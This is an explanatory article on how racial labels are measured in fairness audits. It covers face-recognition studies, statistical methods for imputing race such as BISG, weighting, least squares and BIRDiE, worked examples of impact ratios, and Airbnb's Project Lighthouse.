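An auditor can use skin tone to find differences within a racial label that a count of labels would miss. Mucher and colleagues used software to find the skin in each image, averaged its colour and converted the result to a lightness score from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Among people labelled Black, average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen.

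Shadows and bright lighting change the lightness measure. It also isn't independent of the racial labels, because Gemini labelled most faces with a lightness below 40 as Black. If the classifier relies on dark skin to identify Black people, it will undercount those with lighter skin and make the group look darker than it is.

Other audits classify skin tone on a stepped scale. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and was devised to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It distinguishes lighter tones more finely than darker ones. In the colours Xiang and colleagues used to represent it, the red value differs by 34 points on a 0–255 scale across the four lightest types, as much as it does between the two darkest. The newer Monk scale has ten steps and covers darker skin in more detail, but Mucher and colleagues found it hard to tell neighbouring steps apart by sampling colours.

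People also disagree about which step on a skin tone scale applies. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), the skin tone that participants chose for themselves in a photograph matched experts' choices only about half the time. Between two of the project's three data suppliers, agreement was 0.55 for apparent skin tone and 0.99 for ancestry, on a measure where 1 is perfect. An auditor who uses a skin tone scale should check whether a disparity remains after moving people one step.

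### What *Gender Shades* measured

Skin tone became a standard label in audits of face software after *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale and tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified the faces as male or female. Error rates were below 1% for lighter-skinned men and reached about 35% for darker-skinned women.

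Later papers often change both the task and the label when they describe Buolamwini and Gebru's result. *LabellessFace* (2024), for example, describes it as a "misidentification rate" for white males and black females. Misidentification is an error in face recognition, which determines whether two photographs show the same person, but the products tested classified people by gender. The study also grouped people by skin type, which does not correspond exactly to race.

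The result was strong evidence that the products failed some women far more often than others, but weaker evidence that skin tone was the cause. Most of the darker-skinned people came from African countries and most of the lighter-skinned ones from Europe, so the groups also differed in ancestry. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) notes that face shape varies independently of skin tone and cites a follow-up study suggesting that skin tone may not cause the differences in gender classification.

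### Two errors in face recognition

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false non-match is a failure to link two photographs of the same person, who may then have to queue for a manual passport check. A false match links photographs of two different people and can lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

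Skin tone helps explain false non-matches. A badly adjusted camera underexposes dark skin, which leaves the software less detail to compare. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) cites a study in which African Americans had more false non-matches than White people, and poor capture of less reflective skin explained the difference better than race did. The effect varied between cameras, so better equipment or lighting might reduce it.

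The same paper, however, cites research in which African Americans had a higher false match rate that differences in skin tone did not explain. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes an experiment that also suggests darker skin isn't the main cause of lower accuracy for African Americans. The direction of the gap can also vary with age. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) cites a study in which the false match rate was higher for African American than for White men under 40, but lower for those aged 40 or older.

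### Official records and country of birth

The largest tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs developers' algorithms on photographs the developers can't see. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used 18.27 million images from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The mugshots came with a race label, which officials presumably recorded. The other photographs came with only the person's country of birth.

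A police force can use recorded race labels to measure how errors are distributed across the groups in its own files. It can't use them to separate the effects of skin tone, face shape and photograph quality, and the labels may classify many Hispanic people as White, as court records do.

Country of birth is a proxy for ethnicity, not a self-identified or ascribed race label. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that its current search tests use countries with little recent migration between continents, which rules out the United States, Britain and France. NIST groups these countries into East Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. The results therefore can't give a separate error rate for Black Britons or Asian Americans, although they may suggest where to look.

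The size of the differences depends on the algorithm. With one, a search for someone who wasn't in the database produced a false match about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

Part of the gap reflects who is in the database. For many algorithms, the chance of a false match in a search is roughly

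N × FMR

where N is the number of people in the database and FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison. Most false matches involve people of the same sex and region, and the database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If the rule holds for the first algorithm, dividing by these numbers reduces the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. The two groups would then face a similar problem in a database with equal numbers of each.

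Grouping people by region of birth also hides differences by age and sex. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from June 2026, Patrick Grother of NIST showed that one algorithm from 2023 falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, about 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

Grother also reported that some algorithms developed in China have low false match rates on Chinese faces, so high rates for East Asians aren't inevitable. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, its page on one-to-one comparisons, notes that false match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs, and that too few examples of a group in the training data can be a cause. That explanation fits the Chinese results, but country of birth alone can't confirm it. To test it, an auditor would have to retrain an algorithm with different proportions of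 faces from each group and see whether the gap changed.

### Self-reported ancestry

Xiang and colleagues released Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in 2025. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented and were paid. The people shown supplied their own labels, including ancestry, age, pronouns and skin tone. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and checking, legal work and software cost about $450,000 more. These costs help explain why most researchers use photographs from the web and guess the labels.

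The team asked about ancestry because racial categories vary from country to country. Participants could choose several regions, such as Africa or Asia, and narrower areas within them. But ancestry is not the same as race, since a Black American could choose Western Africa, Northern America or both, and "Africa" covers Egyptians as well as Nigerians. The label also can't show how a stranger would classify someone.

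In face detection, software only has to find the face in a picture. The benchmark's results for this task show how much two labels can overlap. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest skin (type VI) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Light skin (type II) | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Lightest skin (type I) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| African ancestry | 0.64 | 0.80 |
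| Asian ancestry | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| European ancestry | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The detector MTCNN performs almost equally badly on people with the darkest skin and people of African ancestry. Many people presumably belong to both groups, so the table can't show whether skin tone or something else associated with ancestry is responsible. To find out, an auditor could compare dark-skinned people of African and South Asian ancestry, and then lighter- and darker-skinned people of African ancestry. RetinaFace has no such gap on the same photographs, so neither group's faces are inherently hard to detect.

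Xiang and colleagues report that groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry had much larger disparities than groups defined by either alone. This supports collecting both labels, but smaller groups also produce more extreme scores by chance. The benchmark's most narrowly defined groups, which combine age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, have a median of nine images.

FHIBE's other annotations can help identify causes that no demographic label captures. Software that detects whole people was more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE, but more accurate for lighter-skinned people on FACET, an older collection. Xiang and colleagues found that one detector's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images showing most of the body, that detector's accuracy no longer differed significantly by skin tone.

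## How a change of label changes a measured disparity

Suppose an auditor has two labels for every applicant, one self-identified and one ascribed by a clerk, and calculates the impact ratio with each. The decisions are the same both times, so any difference between the ratios comes from the people whose labels disagree. The difference depends on how many of these people there are and, often more, on the decisions they received.

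### An ascribed group as a mixture

The clerk's "White" group contains people who identify as White and some who don't, so its selection rate is a weighted average. Write A for self-identified race and L for the ascribed label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l) = Σ P(A = a | L = l) × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, L = l)

The sum runs over every self-identified group a. The first factor is the share of people labelled l who identify as a. When a and l are the same group, this share is the label's precision. The second factor is the selection rate for people labelled l who identify as a.

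The formula becomes much simpler if, among people who identify the same way, the clerk's label makes no difference to the selection rate. With two groups, let r₁ and r₂ be the selection rates by self-identified race, and p₁ and p₂ the precision of the two labels. Then

rate for label 1 = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₂

rate for label 2 = (1 − p₂)r₁ + p₂r₂

and subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (p₁ + p₂ − 1) × (r₁ − r₂)

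If both labels have a precision of 90%, the measured gap is 0.8 times the true gap, so a true gap of 15 points appears as 12. If the two precisions add up to 1, the labels carry no information about race and the measured gap is zero.

In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) derive the same factor and use it to adjust fairness constraints. If the factor is 0.8, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points has to keep the measured gap to at most 4. The result also applies to equality of opportunity, provided the auditor calculates precision only among people whose true outcome is good. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) extends this kind of correction to several groups and to disparities measured as ratios.

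A label's precision depends on group sizes as well as labeling errors. Suppose a clerk records 40% of Hispanic applicants as White and gets everyone else right. In an office with 4,000 White and 1,000 Hispanic applicants, the White label has a precision of 4,000 ÷ 4,400, or 91%, and a true gap of 15 points is measured as 13.6. In an office with 1,000 of each, the precision is 71% and the same gap is measured as 10.7 points. Someone comparing the two offices could easily conclude that the second treats Hispanic applicants better.

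In the court records that Finlay and colleagues studied, the mislabelling would make any gap between White and Hispanic defendants look roughly a quarter smaller than it is, provided that the recorded label itself did not affect the outcome.

Random labelling errors make a disparity look smaller when there are only two groups, but with three or more they can make it look larger. Suppose a system selects 60% of White applicants, 58% of Hispanic applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and a fifth of the people labelled Hispanic are in fact Black. The measured selection rate for Hispanic applicants is then 52.4%, so their gap with White applicants appears to be 7.6 points rather than 2.

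### One transition table, three results

The condition that the label makes no difference is strong, and an invented example shows how much the measured disparity depends on it. An employer has 4,000 White applicants, of whom its system selects 60%, and 1,000 Hispanic applicants. A clerk records 400 of the Hispanic applicants as White and makes no other mistakes, so discordance is 8%. The table shows three ways the system might treat the Hispanic applicants.

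| Effect of the clerk's label | Selected, of the 400 recorded as White | Selected, of the 600 recorded as Hispanic | Impact ratio, self-identified | Impact ratio, ascribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Those recorded as White do better | 60% | 45% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Those recorded as White do worse | 30% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The figures in the second row come from counting the people selected. The system picks 240 of the 400 Hispanic applicants recorded as White and 270 of the other 600, which makes 510 out of 1,000, or 51%. Dividing that by the 60% rate for White applicants gives a ratio of 0.85. By the clerk's labels, the White group has 2,640 selections among 4,400 people, which is also 60%, while the Hispanic group has 270 among 600, or 45%. The ratio is then 0.75.

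All three rows use the same transition table. The employer fails the four-fifths rule under both labels in the first row, only under the clerk's labels in the second, and only under self-identified race in the third.

The last two patterns could easily arise in practice. Those recorded as White would do better if interviewers favour people who look White and the clerk also judges race by appearance. They would do worse if the form defaults to "White" and staff correct it only for applicants who reach an interview, because the uncorrected records would then belong mostly to people the system had already rejected. Texas troopers who recorded drivers as White more often after a failed search created a milder version of the same problem.

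Dividing the measured gap by 0.91, a factor derived from the transition table, corrects it only in the first row, where 13.6 points becomes 15. In the second row, it turns 15 points into 16.5, when the true gap is 9. In the third, it turns 7.3 points into 8, when the true gap is 18.

### Thresholds and weights

An imputed label usually starts as a set of probabilities, and the auditor has to decide how to turn them into a rate for each group. The simplest method is to set a threshold, such as 0.5. The auditor assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds the threshold, excludes people who don't exceed it for any group, and then compares the groups as if the labels were certain.

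The alternative is weighting, which counts each person fractionally in every group:

estimated rate for group r = Σ yᵢpᵢᵣ ÷ Σ pᵢᵣ

The sums run over all applicants. Here yᵢ is 1 if applicant i got the loan and 0 if not, and pᵢᵣ is the probability that applicant i belongs to group r.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two areas, and the auditor knows only the racial make-up of each area.

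| | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved | Approval rate for the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly White area | 700 | 80% | 300 | 60% | 74% |
| Mostly Black area | 300 | 40% | 700 | 20% | 26% |

Overall, the lender approves 68% of White applicants and 32% of Black applicants, a gap of 36 points. A threshold of 0.5 labels everyone in the first area White and everyone in the second Black, so the measured gap is the difference between the two areas' approval rates, 74 − 26 = 48 points. Weighting counts each person in the first area as 70% White and each person in the second as 30% White. The measured rates are then 59.6% for White applicants and 40.4% for Black applicants, a gap of about 19 points.

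Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out where these errors come from. For weighting there is a single source. In a large sample,

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance between belonging to group r and approval, within each area) ÷ (share of applicants in group r)

The covariance is negative if the lender approves members of the group less often than their neighbours. In the example, it is −0.042 for Black applicants in both areas. They make up half of all applicants, so their estimated approval rate is 8.4 percentage points too high. If the predictor also uses surnames, the comparison is with neighbours who have the same surname.

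Weighting is therefore accurate only if race makes no difference to approval among people with the same name and address. If the lender had approved 74% of each racial group in the first area and 26% of each in the second, the true gap would be 19 points and weighting would measure it correctly. The auditor's file would look the same in both cases, so she can't tell whether weighting is accurate without knowing something about how the lender decides.

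Chen and colleagues point out that if the race predictor uses every input a machine learning model uses, the model's output is unrelated to race among people with the same predictor inputs, because the model gives them all the same output. BISG uses only a name and an address, so an auditor would need a predictor with more inputs, and probably a sample of people of known race to build it. The guarantee also covers only the model's output. A loan officer who overrides the model may be reacting to information that the predictor doesn't include.

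The error from a threshold has two sources, which can have opposite effects on the measured disparity. Mislabelling puts neighbours of different races in the same group, which tends to hide differences in how the lender treats them. But the threshold also sorts people by where they live, so differences between areas are attributed to race. In the example, the "Black" group loses 300 Black applicants with an approval rate of 60% and gains 300 White applicants with a rate of 40%.

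Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they had applicants' reported race. They estimated race from the make-up of the census tract alone, because the public data have no surnames. Thresholds exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the exaggeration worse and left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%. The error was smaller at 0.5 because two larger errors partly cancelled out, so a lower threshold isn't safer in general.

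*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* cites two other mortgage studies in which regressions with BISG labels overstated disparities compared with self-reported race. Results like these contributed to criticism of the settlement with Ally Financial. But single labels can also understate a disparity. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove that this happens within any one area, even if the underlying probabilities are perfect, provided that names make no difference to the outcome once race is known. An auditor who uses a threshold therefore can't assume the error goes in a particular direction unless she knows how much outcomes differ between areas.

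Assigning each person a single label also distorts group sizes. Among Florida voters who had reported their race, Chasalow and colleagues overestimated the White share by 5.8 percentage points when they gave each voter the most likely BISG label, and underestimated it by 1.4 points when they added up the probabilities instead.

### Least squares and BIRDiE

Two other methods try to recover the true rates instead of averaging over uncertain labels. Least squares looks for the group rates βᵣ that best explain the outcomes, by minimising

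Σ (yᵢ − Σ pᵢᵣβᵣ)²

where the outer sum runs over applicants and the inner one over groups. If a neighbourhood is 70% White, its approval rate should be 0.7 times the White rate plus 0.3 times the Black rate, and comparing neighbourhoods with different mixtures reveals the two rates.

Least squares gives the right answer if the probabilities are accurate and approval depends on neither name nor address once race is known. If the lender above had approved 68% of White applicants and 32% of Black applicants in both areas, least squares would recover the 36-point gap exactly, while weighting would give a gap of less than 6 points. But in the original example, approval also depends on the area. Least squares then solves 0.7w + 0.3b = 74% and 0.3w + 0.7b = 26%, which gives impossible approval rates of w = 110% for White applicants and b = −10% for Black applicants.

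An impossible rate is a clear warning, but smaller violations give plausible estimates that are too high or too low. In simulations by Fisher and colleagues, least squares became less accurate than weighting or thresholds once location directly changed approval by about 30 points. They suggest estimating race from surnames alone when location affects the decision, which removes that problem but makes the estimates less precise.

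Least squares also needs probabilities that vary enough between people. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) audited incomes in a standard research dataset by predicting race, in four groups, from facts such as occupation and region of birth. The predictions carried about 31 times as much information about the best-measured comparison between groups as about the worst-measured. An auditor could not identify the weak comparison from an overall accuracy figure.

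*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, by McCartan and colleagues, proposes a method that lets location matter. They call it Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation, or BIRDiE. It assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Then, with s for surname, g for area and r for race,

P(y | s, g) = Σ P(y | r, g) × P(r | s, g)

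The lender's records give the left-hand side, BISG gives the last factor, and the method solves for the rates in the middle.

In the mostly White area of the example, suppose 600 applicants have surnames whose holders there are 90% White, and the lender approves 78% of them. The other 400 have surnames whose holders there are 40% White, and the lender approves 68%. A 50-point difference in the White share corresponds to a 10-point difference in the approval rate, so the gap between White and Black applicants in that area must be 20 points. The same calculation also gives 20 points in the other area. Averaging each group's approval rates, weighted by how many of its applicants live in each area, gives the correct overall rates of 68% for White applicants and 32% for Black applicants.

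Real areas have too few people with each surname for this to work directly. BIRDiE therefore fits a statistical model, one version of which lets areas borrow information from one another. It alternates between two steps. It estimates the rates from the current race probabilities, and then updates each person's probabilities according to the outcome:

P(r | s, g, y) ∝ P(y | r, g) × P(r | s, g)

An applicant in the mostly White area might have a surname that gives a 0.6 probability of being Black. If the lender rejects her, that probability rises to 0.75, because the lender rejects Black applicants there twice as often as White ones. Weighting with these updated probabilities gives the same disparity as BIRDiE.

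| Method | Accurate if the probabilities are accurate and | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Labels are correct, or errors happen to cancel | Either |
| Weighting | Race makes no difference given name and place | Understates a gap if neighbours are treated unequally in the same direction |
| Least squares | Name and place make no difference given race | Either; often overstates if location also matters |
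| BIRDiE | Name makes no difference given race and place | Depends on how names affect the outcome |

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters with self-reported race. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of White voters. Three methods estimated this gap from the same BISG probabilities. Weighting gave 24.1 points, assigning each voter the most likely label gave 32.5, and the best BIRDiE model gave 48.5. Single labels understated the gap here, unlike in the mortgage data.

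Party registration is a favourable test case for BIRDiE, because nobody assigns voters to parties by surname. A recruiter who rejected applicants with Spanish surnames would directly violate BIRDiE's assumption. Weighting might do better in that case, if the recruiter saw only names and addresses. Surnames can also reflect national origin within a racial group. McCartan and colleagues give the example of Gupta, which suggests a higher income than the Asian American average. They propose grouping surnames by likely origin and checking whether the estimate changes.

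Surname changes at marriage also cause errors, because a woman who takes her husband's surname gets a race probability based partly on his family's race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) finds that this biases estimates by race and sex even with BIRDiE, although the bias is small for most voters. It recommends reporting how far the results change after replacing or omitting married women's surnames, which is easy only if the file has maiden names.

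### The Los Angeles mortgage test

Fisher and colleagues compared the methods on 54,248 applications for home loans in the Los Angeles area in 2023, including 23,008 from White applicants and 1,823 from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.869 when calculated from the race in the mortgage records. Weighting with standard BISG probabilities had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points, always towards equality, so an auditor would have seen a ratio of about 0.97 and probably not investigated further. Least squares with a different starting point for the probabilities reduced the error to 2.2 points.

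The comparison changes both the estimation method and the racial make-up it starts from. Standard BISG started from the make-up of the whole area, which is 45% Hispanic, whereas only 17% of the loan applicants were Hispanic. The better result started from a make-up adjusted for applicants' incomes, which put the Hispanic share at 26%. The improvement from 10.6 to 2.2 therefore can't be credited entirely to least squares, although least squares and BIRDiE beat weighting and thresholds with each starting point.

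The researchers also tried using the applicants' actual racial make-up, which auditors normally don't have. This should have worked best if everything else in the method were right, but the income-adjusted version did better. That suggests some of the income-adjusted version's errors cancelled out, which they might not do in another city.

The surnames weren't real either, because public mortgage data omit names. The researchers drew a surname for each applicant at random from those common in the applicant's racial group, and repeated this 10,000 times. By construction, names had no effect on approval and no connection with address beyond race. The test shows that the arithmetic works when those assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real borrowers. All three authors work for Stratyfy, a vendor with a possible commercial interest in the result. An independent test on real names would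 be more useful than further simulations.

### Collecting both labels for some people

An auditor can avoid many of these assumptions by asking a random sample of people for their self-identified race and comparing it with the ascribed label. The sample doesn't have to be large to estimate how often the clerk gets a group wrong. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d around a misrecording rate m, she needs about

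n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) ÷ d²

people from that group. With m = 0.40 and d = 0.05, this comes to 369. If the whole group has only 1,000 members, as in the hiring case, about 270 are enough.

In the hiring case, one applicant in five is Hispanic, so a simple random sample would need about 1,350 people to include 270 Hispanic applicants. The auditor could instead sample separately from each ascribed group, but she would then have to weight the answers to match each group's share of all applicants. She should also follow up with people who don't reply, because a larger sample doesn't correct for missing answers.

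A transition table from another organisation is a poor substitute. Even if its clerks made the same mistakes at the same rates, precision would differ between organisations with different group sizes. Finlay and colleagues also found that the mistakes vary widely between states.

Once the auditor has an estimate of the misrecording rate, making it more precise changes her corrected impact ratio very little. In the first row of the hiring table, where the clerk's label has no effect, knowing only that the clerk misrecords between 35% and 45% of Hispanic applicants puts the corrected ratio between 0.746 and 0.754. Yet the table's three rows, which all have a misrecording rate of exactly 40%, have true ratios from 0.70 to 0.85. She mostly needs to learn how the system treated the people whose labels disagree.

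She can estimate this from a sample too, but she needs to contact more people. Suppose she contacts 1,100 of the 4,400 applicants recorded as White, and 100 of them identify as Hispanic. If the system selected 60 of those 100, as in the second row, the selection rate for all such applicants in the file is probably between 52% and 68%, which gives an impact ratio between 0.79 and 0.92. She has ruled out the 0.75 calculated from the clerk's labels, but she hasn't quite established that the employer passes.

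The auditor can still calculate bounds without any outcomes for this group. In the first row, the system selected 2,580 of the 4,400 people recorded as White, and the auditor knows that 400 of them are Hispanic. If the system selected none of these 400, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.42. If it selected all 400, Hispanic applicants had a higher selection rate than White applicants, whose impact ratio is then 0.81. The range is wide, but calculating it requires no assumptions about how the system treated the 400.

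*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) calculates similar ranges for auditors who have race and the model's inputs in separate tables, and compares them with estimates that rely on an assumption about how the tables fit together. For race in the COMPAS data, two estimates came within 0.001 of the true disparate impact figure. For sex in an income dataset, the two estimates were off by 0.05 and 0.16. An auditor wouldn't know how accurate her estimate was, so she should publish the range next to it.

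Mislabelling also raises the number of people needed to detect a disparity at all. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total sample, assuming the auditor divides it between the two groups in the most efficient way:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × (σ₁ + σ₂) ÷ gap)²

Here σ is √(r(1 − r)) for a group with selection rate r, and the two numbers correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 60% and 45%, the auditor needs about 340 people. Singh and colleagues leave errors in group membership for later work, but the mixture formula gives a rough estimate of their effect. If the labels shrink the gap to 0.6 of its size, from 15 points to 9, the auditor needs about 950 people. Comparing error rates requires still more people, because only those with the relevant true outcome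 count. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a test of true positive rates needed around 1.6 times as many people as a test of selection rates.

### Reporting the people whose labels disagree

An auditor with both labels should publish the selection rate for every combination of them, along with the number of people in each. For the second row of the hiring case, the report would look like this:

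| Self-identified | Recorded by the clerk | Applicants | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 4,000 | 2,400 | 60% |
| Hispanic | White | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Hispanic | Hispanic | 600 | 270 | 45% |

A reader can calculate both impact ratios from these three lines, but couldn't reconstruct the lines from the ratios. The lines also show that Hispanic applicants recorded as White were selected at the same rate as White applicants, so something the clerk noticed, or something correlated with it, seems to affect selection. It could be appearance or accent, or the clerk who skips the question may work at a branch with more vacancies. The auditor can test the last explanation by repeating the table for each branch.

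The same breakdown explained why BISG understated the gap in loan approvals at Lendio. An auditor who cautiously dropped people with conflicting labels to clean the data would have missed that explanation. In the hiring case, dropping them would give a ratio of 0.75 and hide that two-fifths of Hispanic applicants were at no disadvantage.

Discordant groups are often small. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) includes a group in its comparisons only if at least 25 people in it have known labels. That is a reasonable minimum for reporting a figure, but a rate near 50% based on 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 points. In the table above, the two groups of Hispanic applicants differ by almost five standard errors. With a tenth as many applicants, they would differ by one and a half, and the auditor would have to combine several hiring rounds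 before drawing any conclusion.

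## Which label answers which question

An auditor who has both labels can publish results for every combination of them, but most auditors have only one, or must decide which to pay for. Researchers have defended four policies: ask people their race, record how others see them, do both, or stop sorting people into races. How well each works depends on how the decision being audited is made. A hiring manager might judge the accounts applicant on sight as she walks in, while a model might score her application from a file before anyone has met her.

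### Asking people

Asking people their race lets them control what an organisation records, and nobody has to guess it from a face or surname. The answers are also fairly consistent. Finlay and colleagues found that two mostly self-reported sources agreed more often than court labels agreed with census data. Population figures come largely from self-reports, so an auditor comparing a lender's applicants with the surrounding neighbourhood needs self-reported labels for the applicants too.

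These arguments are strongest when a decision is made from a file. The file lists the applicant's schools, addresses and past jobs, which reflect how many people treated her and her family over decades. One clerk's impression of her race from a single meeting is a poor summary of that history. Her own answer about her race probably summarizes it better, though still imperfectly.

A manager who judges applicants on sight hasn't seen the race they reported on the form. Suppose he hires 20% of the applicants he takes for Black and 40% of everyone else. Of 100 applicants who identify as Black, he takes 80 for Black and 20 for another race. He hires 16 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, so the selection rate by self-identified race is 24%. Compared with the 40% rate for White applicants, that gives an impact ratio of 0.60. The ratio based on the race he perceives is 0.50. The self-identified figure correctly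 describes the outcome for people who identify as Black, but it understates how strongly he reacts to people he sees as Black.

### Recording how people are seen

Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, reason that a measurement of discrimination should use perceived race, because discrimination generally results from one person's perception of another. A host who rejects a guest because he wrongly thinks the guest is Black has still discriminated. The law recognises this to some extent. Fourteen state attorneys general, in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* of September 2026, describe discrimination as resting on "real or perceived" race, but federal courts have disagreed about whether the main employment statute covers people whose employer is mistaken about their race.

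Kaplan (2024), in *Race and Racialized Populations*, argues that there are no races, only populations that others have racialised. If he is right, ascription produces the groups, so an ascribed label isn't a second-best estimate of some inner fact. A particular clerk's entry may still be a poor record of how others classify a person.

An auditor who uses perceived race must choose whose perception to record. The decision-maker's own perception is closest to the decision, but he is the person under audit and may have a motive to misreport it. Texas troopers recorded the wrong race more often after searches that found nothing. An outside observer has no such motive but may see a different photograph, or see the person in different lighting. The auditor can also ask people what race they think others see, which adds only one survey question but depends on their judging other people's perceptions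 correctly.

The argument for using an observer's label mostly doesn't apply to decisions made from a file. A model that receives no photograph and no name can't use the applicant's appearance, so an observer's label is only a rough substitute for the applicant's self-identification. A recruiter who reads names is an intermediate case. He perceives a race from the name, so an observer who labels photographs won't reproduce his impression.

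### Project Lighthouse

The best-documented audit by perceived race is Project Lighthouse, which the home-rental company Airbnb launched in 2020 after guests had described hosts turning them away because of their skin colour. Basu and colleagues describe the method. Airbnb counts how many of each US guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected. An outside partner looks at the guest's photograph and first name and records the race they suggest. Airbnb then calculates the difference in acceptance rates between two groups, which it calls the acceptance rate gap.

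Much of the design prevents anyone from looking up a particular guest's label. Airbnb first coarsens or removes data until at least k guests share each combination of acceptances and rejections, a property called k-anonymity. Someone who knows that a guest had one request accepted and two rejected will then find at least k matching rows. This wouldn't help if all k rows had the same race label, so the system alters some labels until every set of matching rows contains at least p different ones (p-sensitivity). Encryption prevents Airbnb from reconnecting the partner's photographs to the rows.

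In the team's simulations, the protection raised the smallest change they could reliably detect by up to 20%. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so offsetting a 20% increase takes about 44% more guests. Airbnb has enough guests to do this, but a small employer would not have enough people.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports a broader measure, the share of booking attempts that succeed. In 2021 this was 91.4% for guests perceived to be Black and 94.1% for guests perceived to be white. In 2023 it was 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap fell from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

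The failure rates show a smaller improvement. In 2021, guests perceived to be Black failed to get their booking 1.46 times as often as guests perceived to be white (8.6% against 5.9%), and in 2023 they failed 1.37 times as often (5.2% against 3.8%). The gap between the rates narrowed mostly because failures fell for everyone. The impact ratio would not have revealed the problem. It was 0.97 in 2021 and 0.99 in 2023, because it stays close to 1 when nearly everyone succeeds.

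The figures also do not isolate hosts' decisions, because they include Instant Book, which lets a guest reserve without the host's approval. Airbnb opened Instant Book to more guests and made pending requests harder for hosts to overlook. Either change could narrow the gap even if no host behaved differently.

The partner labels guests using both first name and photograph, but Airbnb now shows hosts the photograph only after a booking is confirmed. A host deciding on a request may therefore see a first name but not a face, so the label no longer records what the host saw. It still describes how people would see the guest in general, which is useful because a gap can persist for reasons unrelated to the photograph. For instance, Airbnb had found that guests perceived to be Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and guests without reviews succeed less often. Airbnb could ask the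 partner to label a sample of first names alone, but those labels would contain more errors, which would make any gap look smaller.

### Keeping both labels

Hanna and colleagues advise collecting several measures of race where possible, and treating the measurement itself as a research problem. People whose labels disagree then provide evidence. For example, if the manager favours Hispanic applicants whom the clerk recorded as White over other Hispanic applicants, he may be reacting to appearance.

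The same comparison should be interpreted differently when a model decides from files alone. Suppose a clerk records each applicant's race by appearance, and the model doesn't receive that label but still gives higher scores to the Hispanic applicants recorded as White. Appearance can't have influenced the scores directly, so something in the files, such as school or neighbourhood, must correlate with it, and the auditor can check the files for such factors.

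This policy is the most informative of the four, but also the most intrusive. It requires collecting sensitive data twice, and people who have reported their own race may resent learning that a clerk recorded it separately. Collecting the second label only for a random sample would limit the intrusion.

### Auditing without racial categories

Benthall and Haynes object to all three policies. They describe a cycle in which institutions assign people to races and sort them into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. The separated groups then get unequal outcomes, which seem to confirm that the categories were real. They think that ignoring race and labelling it both keep this cycle going, so they propose that an algorithm find the segregated groups without being told anyone's race.

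The usual measures of segregation can't do this, because they need the labels first. The dissimilarity index, for example, is

D = ½ × Σ |wᵢ ÷ W − bᵢ ÷ B|

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of White and Black residents in area i, and W and B are the totals for the city. It is 0 if both groups have the same distribution across areas and 1 if they share no area.

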